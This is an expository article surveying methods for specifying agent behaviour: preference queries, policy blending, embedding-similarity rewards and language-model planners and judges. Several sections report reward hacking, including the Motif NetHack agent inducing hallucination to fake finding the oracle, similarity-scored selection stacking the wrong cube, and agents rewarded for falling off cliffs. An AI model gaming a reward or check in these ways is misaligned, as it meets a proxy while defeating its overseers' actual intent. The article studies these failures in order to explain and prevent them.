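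A search that maximises these numbers is maximising a reward, even if it isn't called one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) explicitly assumes that each user has a reward function and infers it from comparisons. To predict choices between behaviours that a person has not compared, engineers usually write the utility as a weighted sum of features, U(x) = θ·φ(x), and fit the weights θ. As with behavioural foundation models, anything missing from the features can't affect the result.

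Other searches use only a ranking. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, tries several settings near its current best guess, then uses a ranking of the results to move the guess towards the best settings, so it never needs a utility. But a ranking of policies doesn't determine how mixtures of them rank. If the owner prefers quiet to careful and careful to fast, she might or might not prefer careful every evening to a coin toss between quiet and fast. Careful has a fitted utility of 0.69 and the coin toss averages 0.55, which favours careful, but these utilities measure how reliably she picks one clip over another, which may not be how much she cares. With only a ranking, someone has to show her the coin toss and ask whether she prefers it to careful.

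She might also prefer policy A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single utility function can represent. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes an alternative that models each pairwise preference separately and looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. If the three preferences are equally strong, choosing among the three policies at random with equal probability would qualify.

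### How many questions it takes

Three policies can be blended in 66 ways if their weights are non-negative multiples of 0.1 that sum to 1. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so six answers, even without errors, can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 blends. Identifying any one of the 66 therefore takes at least seven answers in the worst case.

Seven comparisons may be far too few. If how much the owner likes one blend doesn't help predict how much they like another, each comparison rules out only the loser, and finding the favourite takes 65. Using the blends' features can bring the number closer to seven, since one answer about noise can rule out every loud blend. If the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so finding the favourite reliably takes about 12 comparisons instead of seven.

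Richer answers help. A ranking of three clips has six possible results, so three rankings could in principle be enough. In *DAPPER* (2025), people compared videos of trained robot policies and could answer "Can't decide". The researchers used their answers to estimate how different two policies must be for people to tell them apart. Blends whose weights differ by only 0.1 may well look the same.

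The search is trivial if the robot draws one policy per evening and the owner's utility is a weighted sum of average minutes, breakages and loudness. A blend's utility is then an average of the three policies' utilities, so it can't exceed the best of them, and the owner needs only two comparisons to find the best option. A blend can be better than all three policies only if the owner's preferences are more complex, such as a limit of ten minutes, or if the robot mixes policies within a run.

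### Choosing from a fixed pool

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tests UserAlign, a method that uses a few comparisons by a user to pick one response from a pool that a generative model has already produced. Each pool held either 20 text answers to a question, such as what to cook for dinner, or 40 images. Half of each pool came from random sampling. For the other half, the model first listed different interests that a user might have and then generated a response for each.

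UserAlign represents each response as a list of features and keeps a set of weight vectors θ that might describe the user's preferences. Each query asks the user to compare the response that looks best so far with the one that could beat it by the most under any θ still in the set. If the user prefers A to B, the program discards every θ that scores B higher. It stops when no remaining θ gives any other response more than a small advantage over the current best.

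This method assumes that every answer is correct. The researchers also prove guarantees for a version that allows for noisy answers, but it needs many more queries. They justify the assumption by arguing that people have clear, stable preferences during a short task. If the answers contradict one another and no θ fits them all, the program uses the best-fitting estimate.

UserAlign beat the alternatives with simulated users, most of them language models playing a described persona. The researchers then recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some played a persona and others followed their own taste. They answered 10 queries about food or 20 about images, then compared the chosen response with the generative model's default one. The table shows how often the chosen response won:

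| Task | Random choice from the pool | Best after random queries | UserAlign, half the queries | UserAlign, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, persona | 44% | 78% | 83% | 89% |
| Food, own taste | 44% | 77% | 79% | 86% |
| Images, persona | 47% | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Images, own taste | 42% | 79% | 80% | 82% |

Even random queries raised the win rate by more than 30 points, which was most of the gain. Choosing the queries well added between 3 and 11 points. The smallest of these gains, for people judging images by their own taste, could easily be chance, because each figure has a standard error of three or four points. A session took about seven and a half minutes on average, whereas some behavioural foundation models would need hours of labelling.

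The same procedure could choose among 66 blends if each had a list of features describing its behaviour. But a UserAlign user sees the whole response before accepting it, and the choice applies to one question, whereas a clip shows only one run of a blend, and the robot will go on to act in rooms the clip didn't show. The assumption that people answer without error is also harder to justify for robots, because the same blend can look good in one clip and bad in the next.

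### Setting the blend weights

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to set blend weights directly. They trained 29 language models to summarise radiology reports, 21 to caption images and 16 to write stories, each on a different reward. Their method estimates how much a user cares about each reward from that user's choices, then averages the models' parameters using those estimates as weights.

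Excluding ties, the blends fitted with 100 comparisons per user beat an equal-weight blend 91.7% of the time on summaries, 77.1% on captions and 64.3% on stories. Even ten comparisons produced some improvement on every task. Language models supplied the preferences in these tests. In a small human test, one of the researchers chose captions first as a picture-book editor and then as a magazine editor. In each role, the researcher preferred the blend fitted to it, but was the only participant and knew the hypothesis.

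Fine-tuning the starting model on the same answers often worked better than blending. When the researchers fine-tuned it on each user's 100 choices, the blends won only 38% of decided comparisons against the fine-tuned model on summaries, 36% on stories and 8% on captions. With 500 choices, the blends won 58% on summaries but still only 16% on captions. Composition avoided a training run for each user, but the results were sometimes considerably worse.

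The method also assumes that a user's reward weights are the best blend weights, although *PoEM*'s proof of a similar claim doesn't cover parameter averages. Its estimates of the reward weights are also rough. In simulations, they were on average no more certain after 25 comparisons than before any. This is unsurprising, since 25 answers give at most 25 bits of information about 16 to 29 weights. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) had difficulty estimating even five weights, and its estimates were least accurate for simulated users who cared about several qualities to a similar degree.

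### Learning a preference without showing good options

A program learns θ fastest when it asks people to compare behaviours that its current estimate rates as equally good, but these questions aren't always pleasant to answer. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, compared this strategy with CMA-ES and with a combination of the two. They simulated 100 users, who each ranked four behaviours 30 times. Alignment measures how closely the estimated preference matches the true one, and quality is the average true utility of the behaviours shown. Both have a maximum of 1, and the figures are averages over the session.

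| Method | Alignment, 8 features | Quality, 8 features | Alignment, 32 features | Quality, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative queries | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Combination | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

With eight features, the informative queries taught the program slightly more about the users but showed them no good behaviours. The later journal version, *Improving through Interaction* (2026), explains that the behaviours shown do not improve as the estimate does, because those that the estimate treats as tied then have almost no value to the user either. CMA-ES shows better behaviours, but they are often too alike to rank. The combination of the two methods spreads its options out.

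Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to make expressive gestures. They rated the combination as the most responsive to their input and ranked it first overall. The study relied on their impressions and did not measure whether the combination produced better robot behaviour.

The important difference for specification is whether the user has seen the behaviour they will get. After a session of informative but poor options, the program chooses a behaviour by extrapolating from the fitted utility. If that behaviour includes something objectionable that none of the options did, the user has had no chance to object. Showing it to the user before accepting it takes one more query.

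### What the clips leave out

The fast policy breaks something in about 4 runs out of 100, and the careful policy in 1. If the owner compares one clip of each, about 95 pairs in 100 contain no breakage, and in those she judges by speed and noise. Even if she watches ten clips of the fast policy, the chance that none shows a breakage is two in three.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, give the example of a trip to the airport. The drive takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. Someone who compares single trips will usually prefer to drive. Shao and colleagues propose showing the user a small set of possible trips with their probabilities, chosen so that the weighted average for each objective matches the policy's true average.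 For k objectives, k + 1 trips are enough. The user then sees the three-hour drive, if someone already knows it can happen.

The choice of scenes matters as well as the number of clips. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn that queries drawn from a fixed set of runs may miss rare but informative situations. Their program alters the simulated surroundings, for instance by turning grass into gravel on a delivery robot's route, until two plausible preferences would lead to visibly different behaviour. A search over blends could do the same by putting a vase beside the gap.

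People's standards can also change as they see more options. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, study internal radiotherapy planning for cervical cancer. A clinician may begin by aiming to cover more than 95% of the tumour, then lower the target if every plan that does so brings the bladder close to its dose limit. This revision is sensible, but a program that treats all the answers as coming from one fixed utility will fit a compromise between the old standard and the new one. The clinician may also worry about having missed a better plan, so the researchers' system searches beyond the range the clinician asked for.

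### Directing attention

Even when a clip shows everything relevant, the viewer may not notice it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) considers someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The demonstrations then contain misleading evidence about that distance, and ordinary preference learning spends its early queries correcting for that evidence. The paper's method keeps what the demonstrations taught well, discards their evidence about the neglected feature, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It can also tell the user which feature to watch.

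In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence improved the reward by 13% on average after five queries. Twelve people then tried the system with the correction, with the explanation, with both and with neither. The researchers told them the goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from a laptop, so there was a correct answer to recover. After ten queries per task, the correction and the explanation had each improved the result significantly, and they worked better together. The researchers supplied the true list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether a robot could find them.

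Narrowing people's attention has drawbacks. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. In the simulations, the benefit of explanations sometimes faded with more queries, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the rest.

Merker and colleagues showed people simulated clips because running arbitrary movements on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would have solved that problem, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model learned from such examples tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject. As evidence, they cite *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which compared three robot reward models, trained mostly on successes, with human rankings of real runs. The models ordered pairs as people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time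 for using tools, where guessing would score 50%. In one example, all three models gave high rewards to a run in which the robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid.

A library of decent policies has much the same effect as a safety filter. If no blend ever swings a knife towards a person, we can't learn from comparisons between blends how bad that would be. This does little harm while the fitted utility is only used to rank those blends. It becomes dangerous if an engineer later reuses the utility as a reward for training a new policy, which could do things that no blend did.

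### Rejecting a hack on sight

People can also reject bad behaviour without a rule for each fault, which is the main advantage of asking them. The human judges in Tian and colleagues' comparison penalised collisions, spills and shortcuts that the automatic scores missed. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true score shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The people who wrote the reward for the robot arm had not foreseen that it would flip the red Lego block, but anyone watching would have rejected the trick immediately.

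This protection works only if the hack is visible, it appears in the clip, and the other clip is better. If both blends flip the block, a forced choice only shows which flip the person dislikes less. The Bradley–Terry model also can't distinguish a choice between two good blends from a choice between two bad ones, because adding 10 to every utility leaves its predictions unchanged. One remedy is to include an option to do nothing, as Shao and colleagues do in their model, where it serves as a zero point for the other policies. An owner who would rather clear the table herself than use the best blend could then say so, and the engineer would know to train another policy instead of asking more questions.

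## Matching behaviour to a description by similarity

Comparing clips takes time, and many users would rather type a sentence such as "clear the table without waking the baby". *Lever* and RLZero both accept such a sentence. *Lever* compares it with written descriptions of the policies in its library, while RLZero turns it into a video and selects a policy that produces similar motion. Neither requires the user to specify a reward, but both need a way to measure how well a behaviour matches a description.

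### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a sentence, an image or a video. Engineers train some of these networks on captioned images, so that an image and its caption get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists u and v agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with reusable skills, describes how to use this as a reward. Each state's score is the similarity between its camera image and the goal, and the agent learns to maximise that score.

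Suppose the user asks a robot to place a cup on the table. Placing the cup and dropping it from just above the table end in the same picture, so a score based on the last frame can't tell them apart. A score for the whole video could, but the difference might be small. In this invented example, the instruction has the embedding (3, 4, 1), and the third number reflects how gently the cup lands:

| Video | Embedding | Similarity to the instruction |
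|---|---|---|
| Cup placed gently | (3, 4, 1) | 1.00 |
| Cup dropped | (3, 4, −1) | 0.92 |
| Cup placed gently, filmed from another angle | (4, 2, 1) | 0.90 |

Here moving the camera lowers the similarity score more than dropping the cup does. Real embeddings can also give conflicting measures of similarity. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) shows two photographs with a similarity of 0.96 whose captions have a similarity of only 0.44.

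### Looking up policies by their descriptions

*Lever* stores each policy with a short description of its training objective and environment. A language model splits the user's instruction into subtasks. For example, "Find the fastest exit and collect as much gold as possible" becomes one subtask about the exit and another about gold. For each subtask, the program retrieves the policies whose descriptions have embeddings most similar to the subtask's. Because this search compares text with text, a gold-collecting policy that runs into hazards gets the same similarity score as one that avoids them if their descriptions are the same.

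The program then ranks the retrieved policies. It summarises each policy's behaviour using successor features, and a predictor trained on the results of earlier policies estimates how much reward the policy will earn. From this point on, the search criterion is predicted reward instead of similarity.

To combine policies, the program adds their action values. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that policy i can expect after taking action a in state s, according to its own training reward. The combined agent takes the action with the highest

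Q_new(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a),

and every weight wᵢ is 1 in the experiments. The program considers only actions that appear in the stored experience of all the chosen policies.

There are three search strategies. If an instruction has three subtasks and the program retrieves ten policies for each, they compare as follows:

| Strategy | Policies kept per subtask | Combinations built |
|---|---|---|
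| Targeted | The top-ranked one | 1 |
| Hybrid | The top three | 27 |
| Exhaustive | All ten | 1,000 |

The hybrid and exhaustive strategies use the predictor again to choose among the finished combinations.

The researchers tested the strategies on 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids containing an exit, gold, hazards and a lever, with five random layouts per setting. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on the summed rewards for 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 episodes. When only immediate rewards counted (γ = 0), targeted and hybrid composition performed nearly as well as these agents and sometimes better. They usually needed much less computation, although hybrid composition could be slower than training from scratch when the grids were small. Keeping three policies per subtask gave most of the available gain. Exhaustive search occasionally did better, but with several objectives it often took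 longer than training from scratch.

The agents trained from scratch were an easy standard to match, because they also ignored everything beyond the next step. Such an agent can find a distant exit only if each step towards it is rewarded. The researchers' exit reward encourages progress in this way, so they had already put much of the route-finding into the reward by hand.

### Why adding values fails over longer horizons

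*Lever* did worse when it applied the same addition to policies trained with γ = 0.99, for which later rewards matter almost as much as immediate ones. Each Qᵢ assumes the agent will go on to do what is best for objective i, but the agent may not be able to do this for every objective at once.

Suppose the left door leads to a junction where the agent can take either the exit, worth 10, or some gold, also worth 10, but not both. The right door leads to a slower route where the agent gets both the exit, worth 7, and some gold, also worth 7. The exit policy's values for the left and right doors are 10 and 7, and the gold policy's values are the same. Adding the two policies' values gives 20 for the left door and 14 for the right, so the agent goes left and gets 10 points instead of 14. Adding immediate rewards doesn't cause this problem, because the agent receives all of them.

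The program could avoid the mistake by working backwards from later rewards through the stored transitions. The researchers consider this impractical at large scale, and it also fails if the library lacks a necessary transition.

For policies based on neural networks, *Lever* uses a different rule. One version takes the action with the highest value under any single policy. This resembles the generalised policy improvement that DeepMind tested with coffee and food, but DeepMind's rule evaluates every policy under the new reward, while *Lever*'s compares values from different training rewards. If one designer gave 100 points for gold and another gave 1 for reaching the exit, *Lever*'s rule would nearly always choose the gold policy's action.

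### Specifications the user never sees

The instruction to find the fastest exit and collect as much gold as possible doesn't specify how many extra steps a piece of gold is worth. In *Lever*, the stored rewards determine this. Suppose the exit reward subtracts 1 point per step and the gold reward gives 5 points per piece. With equal weights, the ideal agent takes a detour of up to 5 steps for each piece. If the designer of the gold reward had chosen 50 points, the same instruction would lead the agent to take detours of up to 50 steps.

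Equal weighting therefore doesn't make the subtasks equally important, because their importance also depends on the scales of the rewards. In the grid experiments, each objective adds its own small penalty per step, so a user who adds "and avoid hazards" also unintentionally gives the agent a stronger incentive to finish quickly. A user who doesn't mention hazards gets no hazard penalty, although stepping on one still ends the run. The user can't object to the rewards or the weights because they see neither.

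### Turning a sentence into a video

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes more of its interpretation visible. A video model generates a short clip of the agent doing what the sentence describes. For each frame, the program searches stored images of the agent's past movements for the closest match by cosine similarity. It compares a few consecutive frames at a time because a single image doesn't show speed. Each stored image comes with the body's joint positions and velocities, and the program uses the matched images' states as a demonstration to select a policy from a behavioural foundation model. The process takes about 25 seconds.

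The researchers tried 25 instructions, including "do lunges", "strut like a horse" and "crawl like a worm", on four simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a stick figure. They compared RLZero with agents trained to maximise the similarity between the instruction and their camera images or videos, and with GenRL, which generates a video in the same way but then trains a new policy to match it, taking three to five hours per instruction.

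GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, was given frames from two runs in random order and chose the run that better fitted the instruction. One run always came from a reference agent trained on image similarity with the TD3 algorithm. The table shows how often each method beat the reference over 125 comparisons, and the average similarity between its videos and the instructions. The reference agent's average similarity was 0.908.

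| Method | Win rate | Video–text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on image similarity (IQL algorithm) | 51.2% | 0.926 |
| Trained on video similarity (TD3) | 40.0% | 0.927 |
| Trained on video similarity (IQL) | 44.8% | 0.936 |
| GenRL | 76.8% | Not reported |
| RLZero | 83.2% | 0.933 |

RLZero won 104 comparisons and GenRL won 96, a difference that could easily be chance. RLZero's main advantage over GenRL is speed. A win shows only that a run looked better than the reference agent's, which may have been poor. A model, not people, judged the runs. The researchers cite earlier work in which such models' preferences correlated with people's by up to 79.3%. They also chose instructions partly by what the video model could depict, which favours both RLZero and GenRL.

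A second measure rewarded each method for visiting states like those that RLZero had retrieved. RLZero had the highest average on this measure too, but this mostly shows that it imitates the states it retrieved well. If the generated video misrepresents the sentence, a policy that faithfully copies the video will still score highly.

Users can also supply a video instead of a sentence. The researchers tried 17 clips, including yoga poses, a karate kick and a cat doing a handstand. They compared RLZero with SMODICE, an imitation method that trains a separate policy for each clip. With GPT-4o as the judge, RLZero won 80% of comparisons on the stick figure and all of them on a 3D humanoid.

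RLZero can fail at either of its first two steps. The video model produced poor clips for "kick" and for raising a hand while standing still. The image search sometimes matched backgrounds instead of bodies, or confused the walker's head with its legs, which have almost the same shape. But a user can watch the generated clip and the matched frames, and reject them before the agent moves. When the researchers skipped the video and mapped instructions directly to policies, the win rate on the walker fell from 91.4% to 65.7%, and users no longer had a clip to inspect.

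Some of the reward specification is still implicit in the stored movements. Most of these movements came from agents that explored without a task reward, but this produced few meaningful behaviours for the stick figure, so the researchers added 2,000 episodes from agents trained on ordinary reward functions.

### What happens when agents maximise similarity

Sikchi and colleagues found that the similarity score was often high even when the behaviour differed greatly from the instruction. In their table for RLZero, the IQL agents trained on video similarity had the highest average similarity, 0.936, but beat the reference agent less than half the time. RLZero's similarity was slightly lower, and its win rate was almost twice as high.

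Part of the problem is that similarity depends on things other than task progress, such as camera angle. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between an instruction and camera images of a robot arm correctly pressing a button. The similarity fluctuated, and often fell as the arm got closer to succeeding. When they compared images of five tasks from three viewpoints, the embeddings grouped by camera angle instead of by task.

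The researchers repaired the score by retraining the image network on 500 images from several viewpoints, dividing each task into stages and measuring only changes in the direction of each stage's goal. On eight simulated tasks, agents trained with the repaired score did about as well as agents trained with the benchmark's handmade reward. But the repaired score supplemented a reward for completing the task, so someone still had to define success. The researchers also collected the intermediate stages' target images by hand, although they show that other models could generate them.

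Similarity scores can also fail to reflect the logic of an instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, reversed recordings of correct behaviour, added "do not" to instructions and swapped the order of steps. The altered pairs still got high scores. The researchers then used similarity as an extra reward in three games where the ordinary reward is rare. Two kinds of agent trained this way scored 49% and 41% lower than an agent with a bonus for exploring, and both did worse than an agent with no extra reward. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received the similarity reward for falling off cliffs.

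These agents could learn almost any behaviour, whereas a search over blends has far fewer options. A closer comparison comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, who kept a robot's diffusion policy fixed and trained a small program to choose among 24 sequences of starting noise. The robot's task was to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a blue cube nearby as a decoy. In four training runs, the program learned to choose noise that maximised the similarity between the final image and the instruction, as measured by an image–text model called LIV. In four others, it learned from the simulator's record of whether the robot had stacked the red cube. Adding up the 64 test attempts from each run gives:

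| Noise chosen by | Red cube stacked | Blue cube stacked | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 81 of 256 | 72 of 256 | −0.170 |
| Similarity | 16 of 256 | 177 of 256 | −0.163 |
| True success | 226 of 256 | 17 of 256 | −0.177 |

The fixed policy could do the task well, but the similarity score selected the wrong behaviour. The most successful choices had the lowest similarity. But when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, wrong-cube stacks did not reliably increase, perhaps because LIV's scores barely distinguished the cubes. In a second task, choosing by similarity did not reliably make the robot open the wrong drawer either.

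### One lookup or many candidates

*Lever* uses similarity only to retrieve a policy, and RLZero uses it only to retrieve stored images. If *Lever* retrieves the wrong policy, the user gets an ordinary policy for another task. RLZero searches millions of images, but the agent produced them before anybody wrote the instruction, so none of them was stored because it scored well. Each search also looks for a match to a specific image, and a bad match affects only one frame of the demonstration.

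Training on similarity is riskier because the agent keeps producing new behaviour and repeats whatever scores well. But the cube experiment shows that a small, fixed set of candidates isn't always safe either. The robot already stacked the blue cube in 28% of its attempts, so the search didn't need to find any unusual new behaviour.

Luo and colleagues explain when this happens. If a search favours high scores only slightly, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. If the search favours them strongly, the highest-scoring outcomes dominate. A bad outcome can therefore become more common without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than most other failures.

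There is less direct evidence on whether the damage grows steadily with more optimisation. Luo and colleagues tracked it for Robometer, a learned model that estimates success from video, not for LIV's similarity score. In a task where the robot had to open the middle drawer, they tested it at four points in training:

| Training iterations | Change in success rate (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
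|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement. The evidence on similarity itself comes from outside robotics. *Visual-ERM* (2026) describes models that learned to write code reproducing an image. Their image-similarity reward rose quickly and then levelled off, but their output did not consistently improve.

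Luo and colleagues suggest running the existing policy before training, labelling each outcome, and checking whether the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they compete with. This check took 120 to 512 attempts, and its predictions held in all nine of their studies, which used learned reward models instead of similarity scores. An engineer could do the same with a sample of blends before searching for the one that best matches a sentence. For the cup, someone would have to watch the runs and label the drops as failures, a judgement that is not in the sentence "place the cup on the table".

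## Language models as planners and judges

A language model could do some of the watching and labelling that a similarity score needs, because it can read an account of what happened and compare it with the user's request. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses one model this way to train a policy library, and a second to write the program that combines the policies. Other researchers ask a model to judge finished behaviour.

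### Five skills and a program

MaestroMotif plays NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of kinds of monsters. The researchers described each of five policies, which they call skills, in a sentence or two. The Discoverer explores a level and fights what it meets. The Descender and the Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out which items are cursed.

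For each skill, the language model Llama 3.1 70B was given pairs of recorded game situations and chose the one in each pair that better matched the skill's description. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices, as is also done with human comparisons, and trained the skill on the resulting reward.

To use the library, someone types a task, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B writes a program that runs one skill at a time. This program is a blend in which a single policy has all the weight at any moment. Nobody trains it on the new task or writes a reward for that task, but people and models make many judgements about intent along the way:

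| Decision | Who decides | In the NetHack experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Which skills to train | Researchers | A Merchant and a Worshipper, but no spellcaster |
| How to describe each skill | Researchers | The Merchant must not steal from shops |
| What the judging model sees | Researchers | Game messages, the player's level and depth, and recent changes in them |
| Which situation fits better | Llama 70B | One choice per pair, or neither |
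| How choices become rewards | Researchers | No reward for most situations, and less for repeats |
| When a skill may start and must stop | Researchers describe, Llama 405B writes code | The Merchant needs a shopkeeper nearby |
| How to alternate skills in training | Researchers describe, Llama 405B writes code | Explore each level on the way down and up |
| What the new task is | User | Reach a certain level after finding food |
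| Whether the program does the task | Llama 405B | Up to three rounds of revision |

Some of the less obvious decisions matter a lot. Hiding the player's statistics from the judging model reduced performance to almost 30% of its full value. The wording can also be risky. The Ascender's description instructs the judge to favour leaving the level "no matter the consequences", even though the agent could walk into a monster on the stairs.

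Only the last two decisions recur with each new task, and writing a program takes less than a minute and costs a few cents. However, the user may have to supply more than the task. One task was to discover a side branch called the Gnomish Mines, eat there when hungry, and then reach the oracle's level. The prompt also specified how the branches connect, which skill finds food, and that the player should hurry on without exploring after eating. Writing these details is much easier than writing a reward, but they are part of the specification, and someone who had never played NetHack could not have written them.

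The search criterion is the model's own judgement. Llama 405B writes a small test that imitates the game, runs its program in the test, reads the record and judges whether the program follows the strategy. If not, it tries again. This improved the 405B model's programs but did not help smaller models. The same error about NetHack could appear in both the program and the test, and the model would then approve a program that fails in the real game. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the check is not foolproof, and suggest letting the model learn from real games or training the planner by reinforcement learning. They note that the second option raises the question of what reward the planner should optimise.

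### How well it plays

The table compares MaestroMotif with a language model that plays the game directly, an earlier method called Motif that trains an agent on a reward from a language model's preferences for the whole task, and an agent trained on the true task reward plus the game score. The first three rows give success rates, and the others give average counts.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Model plays directly | Motif | Task reward and score |
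|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach the oracle's level | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trades with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Items with price identified | 0.47 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Agents trained on embedding similarity reached the Mines 3% of the time and scored zero on every other task. On three longer tasks, including the one that involves getting hungry, MaestroMotif succeeded 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9% of the time. Motif, embedding similarity and a language model playing directly never succeeded on any of the three.

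The advantage of composition is large, since the trained agents needed several days of GPU time for each task. Part of it comes from a skill library that suits the test. The same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks, and they trained the Merchant and Worshipper to do almost exactly what the last three rows measure. Extra information in MaestroMotif's prompts does not seem to explain the gap, because the researchers also gave everything in those prompts, including the finished code, to the language-model player and Motif, and neither improved much on the six tasks in the table.

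Training the skills together also mattered. The agent failed to learn most of them when each was trained in separate episodes, probably because it has to explore and survive before it can meet a shopkeeper. A library of policies that each work alone may therefore be hard to get.

### A hack from two rewards

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) had Llama 2 compare pairs of NetHack's messages, such as "The door opens.", and turned its choices into a reward. An agent trained on this reward alone earned a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The paper is also the source of a well-known warning about combining rewards.

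The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The environment gave 50 points for this, and agents trained only on those points made no progress. An agent trained on the points plus Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. Hallucinating players see monsters as other characters, so the agent stayed close to another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

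The Motif paper calls this misalignment by composition, meaning that an agent misbehaves when it optimises two rewards together, although each leads to good behaviour alone. The task reward was already wrong before the two were combined, despite what the name suggests, because it rewarded finding anything that looked like the oracle. The agent trained on it alone never exploited this flaw, presumably because it was too weak to find either the real oracle or a false one. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, which made it capable of exploiting the flaw. In a modified task that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still did well, though it succeeded less often.

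The hack also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. A person reading the two prompts could not have told which one led to the hack.

Neither paper tests whether combining policies can produce a similar hack. If every library policy were exactly optimal for its own reward, *PoEM*'s proof would apply, and a product blend would behave like an agent trained on the sum of the rewards and exploit the same loophole. Real policies are far from optimal. Suppose the hack needs three steps, and the library's best policy for each step succeeds 50%, 2% and 20% of the time. Even a program that switches policies at the perfect moments would complete the hack in only 0.2% of runs (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2). Reinforcement learning could raise the success rate of each step, but a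 search over fixed policies can't raise any of them.

The library might, however, contain a policy that reliably hunts, one that eats whatever is available and one that avoids fights. Each is sensible on its own. If each succeeds at its step 90% of the time, a program that runs them in the right order completes the trick in 73% of runs. A search that scores programs by the faulty success test would favour that program. MaestroMotif's own tasks require the agent to reach the oracle's level rather than find the oracle, which should close this loophole.

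### Scores and comparisons

A language-model judge can score each finished behaviour, for example from 0 to 100 (scalar judging), or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). Scoring the 66 blends of three policies takes 66 judgements. Comparing every pair takes 2,145, or twice that if the engineer shows each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament takes only 65.

Showing a judge the answers in both orders is a sensible precaution, because many judges favour answers in a certain position. Scalar judging avoids this bias but produces many ties.

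*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, using GPT-5 as the judge and the dataset's own reference scores. In the table, accuracy counts a tie as half right. The last column shows the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieved.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy | Improvement achieved |
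|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

When the judge gave two answers the same score but their reference scores differed, its pairwise choice was right 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs include 500 very easy ones, which make both scoring and pairwise judging look better than they are. Pairwise judging did not always help as much when there were four answers to choose from and a limited number of comparisons.

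### Agreement with people

The most commonly quoted figures for judges come from a 2023 benchmark of chat answers, where GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time and people agreed with one another 81% to 82% of the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and adds a harder test, which deliberately used close cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to everyday questions, and three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality. The models' average scores matched the experts' groupings 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

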